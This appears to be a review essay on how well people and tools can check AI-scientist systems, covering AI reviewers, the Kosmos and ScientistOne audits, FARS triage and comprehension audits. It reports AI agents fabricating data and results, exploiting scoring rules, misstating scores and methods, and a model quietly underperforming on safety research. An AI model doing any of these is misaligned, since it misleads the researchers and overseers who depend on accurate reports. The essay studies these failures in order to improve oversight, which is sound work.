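*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) offers some evidence that AI reviewers do not give every paper the same score. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude reviewed papers that five AI-scientist systems had written from the same proposal. One system's paper scored 3 out of 5 and the other four scored 1. But the test used only one proposal, and the top-scoring system stood out most for how clearly it described its method. Without human grades for the same papers, the scores could reflect good writing as much as good research.

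Tests against known faults are less encouraging. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark that asked models to find real errors in scientific manuscripts. The best model found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were real. At those rates, a model checking manuscripts with 100 errors would raise about 346 alarms, of which 21 would be real. The models are now old, and some of the "false" alarms may be errors that nobody had recorded. The paper also cites MLReplicate, a benchmark of six autonomous research systems, in which 59% of the papers that automated reviewers accepted contained fabricated or unsupported claims.

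Researchers could add the missing control cheaply by giving the same AI reviewers the human authors' own papers, along with papers that experts had already graded, without saying which were which. One review from refine.ink, the strongest of the outside tools, was worth $60. If the AI reviewers ranked the papers roughly as the experts did, a supervisor could use the AI rankings to decide which papers a person should read first.

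### Accurate records and weak conclusions

Kirgis and colleagues examined the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had saved, and found no significant sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper look better. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed, although seven of the 11 collaborators had expected selective reporting. Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible score, called the paper's honesty "commendable".

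Subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five cases before the final draft. This is a modest success for checking at each stage, but it is uncertain how often such checks fail, because the researchers could count only the cases that they or the main agent noticed.

These papers would therefore have passed several of the checks that work in systematic reviews. A reader could trace each number to the code that produced it, and the agents reported their failed experiments. Passing these checks did not make the conclusions sound. The TabPFN agent's log accurately recorded six failures, but they do not rule out that another approach would work. The Personas agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, so even accurate counts could be weak evidence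 about personality.

Whether the agent's reporting seemed honest also depended on what the researchers counted as dishonest. Some collaborators argued that giving up early and writing a negative paper resembled gaming the task, because the agent had found an easy way to finish. The design may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and not letting the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing. A review team, by contrast, can publish a review that found no eligible trials, and readers will accept it as a legitimate result.

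Other tests have found far more misconduct. Gulluoglu and colleagues cite SciIntegrity-Bench, which recorded integrity problems in 34.2% of 231 runs with seven models. When data were missing, every model made up data instead of saying that the analysis was impossible. The benchmark was designed to tempt models into misconduct. Kirgis and colleagues did not try to tempt their two agents, so the agents' honesty may not extend to projects that cannot be done.

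### How much two cases can show

With only two papers, the study is weak evidence about how often agents succeed. If an agent produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time, the collaborators' median forecast, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even with a 77% success rate, both would fail about one time in 20. The logs are stronger evidence because the same mistakes appear on two unrelated questions.

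Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own framework, and saw most of the same failures. They report no expert grades for this run. The new agent used a real dataset that had shifted over time or place, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It also handled its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and it had little left when it found one worth testing at scale.

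The graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they were co-authors of the study, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa's review includes a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is the bias a sceptic would expect. Most of the serious objections do not depend on this bias, however. Readers can check for themselves that six failed signals do not prove a general impossibility, and that the TabPFN paper described its alarm test in two incompatible ways. Only one set of authors graded each paper, and no outside expert graded either paper blind.

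Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway fashion. They recruited collaborators with other views, ran pilots to improve the agents' chances and released the graders' reviews. They withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of the two projects because the human authors' paper was not yet public. Still, the team chose the questions and decided what counted as a failure.

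The agents also worked under tighter limits than the human authors, who spent months on their papers and used far more computing. The researchers reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This answers the concern about budget well, but the concern about time less well, because people often notice that an approach is hopeless only after working on it for weeks, and no human team attempted the same task in six days.

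These limits matter more for claims about capability than for claims about oversight. Showing that AI agents cannot do open-ended research would require many more questions and current models. A single case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and the runs produced several. For example, an exploration rule did not lead to exploration, and an AI review found the fatal flaw but did not get it fixed. A better model might follow the rules, but the safeguards would still have the same weakness whenever the model had a reason not to follow them.

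The study also tested human oversight only in an easy case, because both papers were so poor that the graders had no trouble rejecting them. The study does not show whether they would have caught a well-written paper with one subtle error in its data, which is more dangerous. The graders also had unusual knowledge, since Nguyen could confirm from experience that the agent's signals do not work. A supervisor who gives an agent a new question has no such experience. Even with these advantages, the team spent more than a hundred hours reading logs from a handful of runs.

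### Other sciences and newer models

A parallel study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Real Science Is Harder Than Benchmarks*, tested five AI research systems in the natural sciences and neighbouring fields. The systems worked on the subjects of recently published papers, and independent experts compared the results with the originals. According to Gulluoglu and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, no system matched the scope or depth of the original work, and repeated runs of one system gave different results. The graders also found severe hallucinations, major gaps in the systems' coverage of the literature and overconfident conclusions, even though the answers were already public. The overconfidence contrasts with the heavy hedging in the shadow evaluations, so a supervisor cannot assume that AI scientists err in one direction.

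Gulluoglu and colleagues ran three case studies, first with AI systems working alone and then with AI assisting human experts. In one, the systems had to find predictors of which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. Kosmos, an AI scientist, worked for about eight hours and produced a polished report claiming several discoveries. It had treated two nearly identical datasets from one research group as independent, so a result that appeared in both looked like a replication. It had also missed two important datasets.

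Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5, asked the same question, missed the same two datasets, which the human experts knew to include. Comparing the three searches to estimate what was missing would have given no hint of either dataset.

The human team then prepared a clean dataset and gave it to the AI systems. The team's own model scored about 0.61 to 0.63 at telling responders from non-responders, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kosmos used a similar method on the same data and averaged 0.51. It tried a narrower range of models, and the better data did not make up for that.

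The exception was a task with a clear score, predicting properties of drug-like molecules from small datasets. Kosmos clearly beat the human expert on two of three properties and roughly tied on the third. ChatGPT appeared to do even better on one property, with a reported correlation of 0.78, but it had relied on irrelevant columns, such as notes on the experimental procedure. Its correlation fell to 0.26 on cleaned data. The researchers graded work that competed with their own, and their comparisons are informal, but ChatGPT's error could be found without relying on an expert's taste.

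Developers of AI scientists report similar weaknesses. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the 2026 paper on a system called The AI Scientist, lists underdeveloped ideas, weak rigour and false citations among the system's common failures, although one of its three submissions passed review at a workshop. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, AI agents designed three psychology studies with human participants, analysed the data and wrote the papers, in which expert reviewers found contradictions and exaggerated claims.

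Newer models have since replaced all the models used in these tests. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not test Fable 5 as a researcher in the first study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. As of early December 2026, they appear to have published no results from the planned tests, so nobody can yet say whether the failures persist.

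*Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a benchmark of 15 open problems, could supply a larger sample. Each problem builds on an existing paper whose author proposed a direction for further work and set the conditions for success. The agent receives the paper, its code and its data, and must submit a follow-up paper along with its own code and logs. Graders use separate scoring guides for the research direction and for integrity. Fixing the direction and conditions in advance gives graders something like a review protocol to mark against. It also removes part of what the shadow evaluations tested, because an agent that must follow a set direction has fewer chances to show whether it would recognise a dead end and start again.

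## Audits of AI scientists in use

Kosmos, the AI scientist that mistook two nearly identical datasets for a replication, already uses one of the reviewers' safeguards. Every statement in its reports cites either a published paper or a notebook, a file that holds analysis code and its output. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours, writing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers in an average run (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Nobody is likely to check all of that, so the citations are meant to take a sceptical reader straight to the evidence behind a statement.

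### What experts made of 102 statements

Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos, took 102 statements from three reports it considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The percentages below come from the paper, and the counts are the only whole numbers that fit them.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
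| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But if interpretations were as reliable as the other statements, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time.

The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. This made the test more independent, because an expert who reran Kosmos's code would have repeated its mistakes. But it means that the 79.4% measures whether the statements were true, not whether the citations supported them.

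When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the company clarified it or added information and asked again. This probably raised the score a little, and ordinary readers of a Kosmos report don't get that help.

Mitchener and colleagues blame the weak interpretations on a tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Errors in the findings behind those interpretations could also explain the weakness. Suppose that each interpretation relies on three findings, that each finding is right 84% of the time (the combined rate for the first two rows), and that Kosmos then reasons perfectly. All three findings would be right about 59% of the time, close to what the experts found. Checking the findings would fix the interpretations if most errors come from the findings, but if Kosmos reasons badly, someone has to question its reasoning.

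Either kind of check takes a lot of work. An average report contains three or four discovery stories, and each story makes about 25 claims and draws on eight or nine agent runs. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims in each story would be wrong. If an expert needed two hours to redo each run, as Mitchener and colleagues estimate for a notebook, checking one story would take 16 to 18 hours. They acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

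For some discoveries, the company used its own data analysis agent to test Kosmos's claim five times on the same data, and all five runs supported it. Kosmos uses that agent for its analyses, so the five runs could miss the same errors Kosmos missed. Tests on data that Kosmos had not seen are better evidence, and the company also ran some of those.

### Testing Kosmos against random genes

Researchers outside the company have also audited Kosmos. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) rebuilt the analysis behind three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced in radiation biology, then asked whether randomly chosen genes would have done just as well.

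In the first hypothesis, Kosmos proposed that cells whose DNA-repair genes are more active before radiation respond to it more strongly through p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. Only four cell lines had complete data. In those, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction, with a rank correlation of −0.40. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least as strong.

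Nusrat and Nusrat call this result false. More accurately, the data could not have settled the matter, because with four cell lines even a perfect ranking turns up by chance one time in 12. Kosmos's mistake was to present such weak evidence as an interesting discovery.

The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation would predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond. OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the response, and 34% of random genes did at least as well. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes did at least as well. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

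Nusrat and Nusrat's test may be too lenient. A match rate of 0.39% among 10,000 random genes means that about 39 of them did as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found the gene by scanning thousands of genes for the strongest correlation, some would have looked this good by luck. Comparing CDO1 with a typical gene does not rule that out. Testing it on new data would, but the audit reused the datasets Kosmos had analysed, a limitation they acknowledge.

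The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. Among 248 patients, higher scores were associated with more recurrence, and the probability of such a result by chance was 0.7% on a standard test. The 12 genes also ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random sets of 12 did, but 37% of the random sets showed an effect at least as large. Many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, so a random handful can often predict recurrence. Nusrat and Nusrat classed this hypothesis as uncertain.

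If OGT and CDO1 count separately, one of the four claims held up, one was uncertain and two failed. Four claims in one field are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right, but the method is useful because auditors don't need reference answers, only a calculation of what chance would produce.

### Why a source does not settle an inference

A reader who followed the link for the 12-gene claim would find real code and a correct number. But the number does not show that these particular genes matter. That depends on how other sets of genes perform, and the notebook might not include that comparison.

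Provenance therefore lets a reader check claims one at a time. But an inference from several claims also depends on how they relate and on what evidence is missing, and no single link can show either. For example, a reader could have confirmed that each of Kosmos's two nearly identical datasets showed the effect without noticing that they were not independent evidence.

Ding and colleagues make the same point about medical AI. An evidence-synthesis agent can classify every study correctly and still reach a conclusion that publication bias or a difference between patient groups would overturn. GRADE prompts reviewers to look for such flaws. An AI scientist could state the assumptions that connect its claims, so a checker would at least know what to question.

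### Ranking the checks

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by whether passing means the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

| Rank | Check | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof assistant verifies every step | Mathematics |
| 2 | A program runs against tests or withheld data | Coding agents |
| 3 | A physical measurement or a simulator | Robotic laboratories |
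| 4 | A source for each statement | Literature synthesis |
| 5 | A substitute score, sometimes from another model | Systems that repeat experiments to improve a metric |
| 6 | Expert judgement | People working with AI |
| 7 | Agreement between AI agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | AI judges |

Most AI-scientist research relies on the lower half of this ranking. Ding and colleagues also warn that one system can fall under several ranks. With Kosmos, for example, anyone can rerun a data analysis (rank 2), look up a literature statement (rank 4) and ask an expert about an interpretation (rank 6). A reader impressed by the reproducible code may trust the interpretation too much.

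Ranking expert judgement below sources is debatable. The ranking makes sense as a measure of resistance to cheating, because an AI can probably mislead an expert more easily than it can make a non-existent paper appear in a database. It makes less sense as a measure of truth, since experts refuted a fifth of the statements in the Kosmos audit even though every statement had a source.

Outsiders often cannot apply even the stronger checks, because the records are missing. Most of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues coded do not release random seeds or execution logs. 71% release their prompts, but only 38% report any check of whether their ideas are new, and a third do not disclose how they selected their results.

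Logs are also of limited help in tracing failures. Ding and colleagues cite research in which leading models, given the log of a failed multi-agent project, identified the step where it went wrong only about 14% of the time.

Nine of the 24 systems use each result to decide what to do next. Seven of them base that decision on an internal score, and an eighth uses feedback only according to its developers. The ninth, a materials-science platform called CAMEO, uses physical measurements and predates language-model agents.

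The figures on released material are more reliable than the others. One person coded all the systems. A second person coded ten of them from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first 90% of the time on what had been released, but only 60% of the time on novelty checks and on how results were selected. The survey did not test whether the released code runs.

### Rerunning the code behind 75 papers

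In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) did run the code. They had five AI research systems write papers on five computer engineering problems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers. Each system tackled each problem three times, producing 75 papers. The audit covered four questions.

- Does the reported score match the score from rerunning the program?
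- Does the program break the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring method?
- Does every reference exist?
- Does the paper describe the method that the program uses?

A program answered the first question by rerunning the code and the third by searching scholarly databases. Language models judged the second and fourth by majority vote.

| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
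|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The failures had different causes. In AI Scientist-v2, the part that wrote the paper received scores from every stage of the project and sometimes reported the score of a different version of the program. One paper gave a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. In AutoResearchClaw, the writing stage was not given the program's logic, so it made up algorithms to describe. A DeepScientist paper claimed that higher was better on a measure of cost, which made the worst result look like the best.

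A person could miss all of these errors when reading the finished paper, but each is easy to find with the code and logs, which makes them good targets for review-style checks. On most of the problems, the best of each system's three attempts matched or beat the human solution, so a misleading paper often described a competent program.

ScientistOne did best in every column, but the same team designed both the system and the audit, and the system checks its drafts for several of the faults that the audit counts. The other four systems had to be adapted to the tasks. Meng and colleagues say AI Scientist-v2's design did not suit the problems, so its results on rule-breaking and method descriptions should not be compared with the other systems' results. The samples are also small, so a system that passes 12 tests out of 12 could have a true pass rate as low as 78%.

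People confirmed the problems that the first three checks flagged, but this cannot reveal problems that the checks missed. The checks missed at least one case, in which a DeepScientist program rearranged data in a way that inflated its score. The audit treated this as rule-breaking elsewhere, but did not count it here because only two of the five AI judges flagged it.

The audit also tests whether a reference exists but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and it does not test conclusions. An AI reviewer running on a version of the model that wrote the papers accepted only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers. It often criticized them for lacking comparisons with published methods. Three ScientistOne papers on one problem scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute the rejections partly to exaggerated wording, such as "near-optimal", which the system's own checks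 did not fully catch.

Tracing claims to sources can fail even in a system built around it, such as ScientistOne. In its single mismatch between method and code, the paper described "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the program followed fixed rules and never called a language model.

A similar project reports smaller but still substantial error rates. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links claims to source passages, code and experiments. Its developers measured "claim drift", the share of accepted claims that do not match the evidence attributed to them. Across three research topics, the rate was between 3.6% and 16.7%, lower than for three other systems. Here too, the developers audited their own work.

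### More papers than people can read

These audits depend on people having time to follow up, and that gets harder as output grows. An AI scientist called FARS ran for more than 417 hours from February 2026 and produced over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool to help people decide which of FARS's papers to read.

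The tool maps 103 FARS papers, placing similar ones near each other. It colours each paper by its score from an automated reviewer and sizes it by how much it differs from the rest. Other views show which criticisms often occur together and how they change over time. Weak comparisons, missing related work and poor statistics were more common in low-scoring papers. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so Pal and Mueller suggest that people concentrate on borderline cases instead of reading every paper equally closely.

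This could reveal habits that a reader of one paper would not notice, such as repeatedly choosing weak baselines. But the scores and criticisms come from the same automated reviews, so the link between them shows what the reviewer dislikes, not which papers are wrong. Pal and Mueller say that the tool does not validate scientific claims.

The papers most likely to escape attention are those with a serious flaw that the AI reviewer missed. A supervisor could guard against this by also reading some papers at random, but a few would not be enough. If ten random papers from the 103 were all sound, as many as 25 of the others could still be faulty.

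Reading a random sample of an AI's work can also mislead if faults cluster in one kind of task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, which undermines the assumption that an AI's errors are honest mistakes spread evenly across its tasks. Suppose an agent does 900 routine tasks, 2% of them faulty, and 100 safety tasks, 20% of them faulty. A random sample of all 1,000 would give an estimated fault rate of about 4%, which is correct overall but far too low for the safety tasks. Sampling each kind of work separately would reveal the difference, as long as the supervisor knows which kinds to separate.

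### Whether people still understand the work

AI companies already rely on AI for much of their own research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90%. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

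The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that any part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous speeds the project up at most fivefold, which makes it tempting to review less.

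To see whether this is happening, Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests in public code from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. Pull requests are proposed changes that other people can review before the changes join the shared code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%.

The share of changes that got a human review fell less than one might expect. For changes with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. It was usually somewhat lower for changes with detected AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The only clear fall was among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about 50% to below 30%. Some of that fall reflects a changing mix of projects, since it was smaller among projects active throughout.

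By June 2026, the number of comments that reviewers wrote per 1,000 lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it. Code per contributor had nearly tripled, so reviewers were probably writing about as many comments as before, spread over much more code. Comments are a crude measure of attention, and automated tools may now catch the small faults that people used to point out. Companies' private code may follow a different pattern.

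Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly through comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Without AI help, they must explain the design, their choices and the results. They do not have to explain what happens inside the trained model, since nobody in the field fully can. If they fail, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until they have fixed the gap in their understanding.

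Auditors need a modest number of meetings to detect a widespread problem. If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of all projects, auditing 17 randomly chosen projects gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose projects that show warning signs.

No company has tried the idea yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. The proposal calls for little notice before the meeting because people might cram for it. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access might hesitate to fail its staff.

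Passing would also be limited evidence that the research is right, because a team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still share its mistaken assumption. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists could have explained the aether fluently, though it does not exist.
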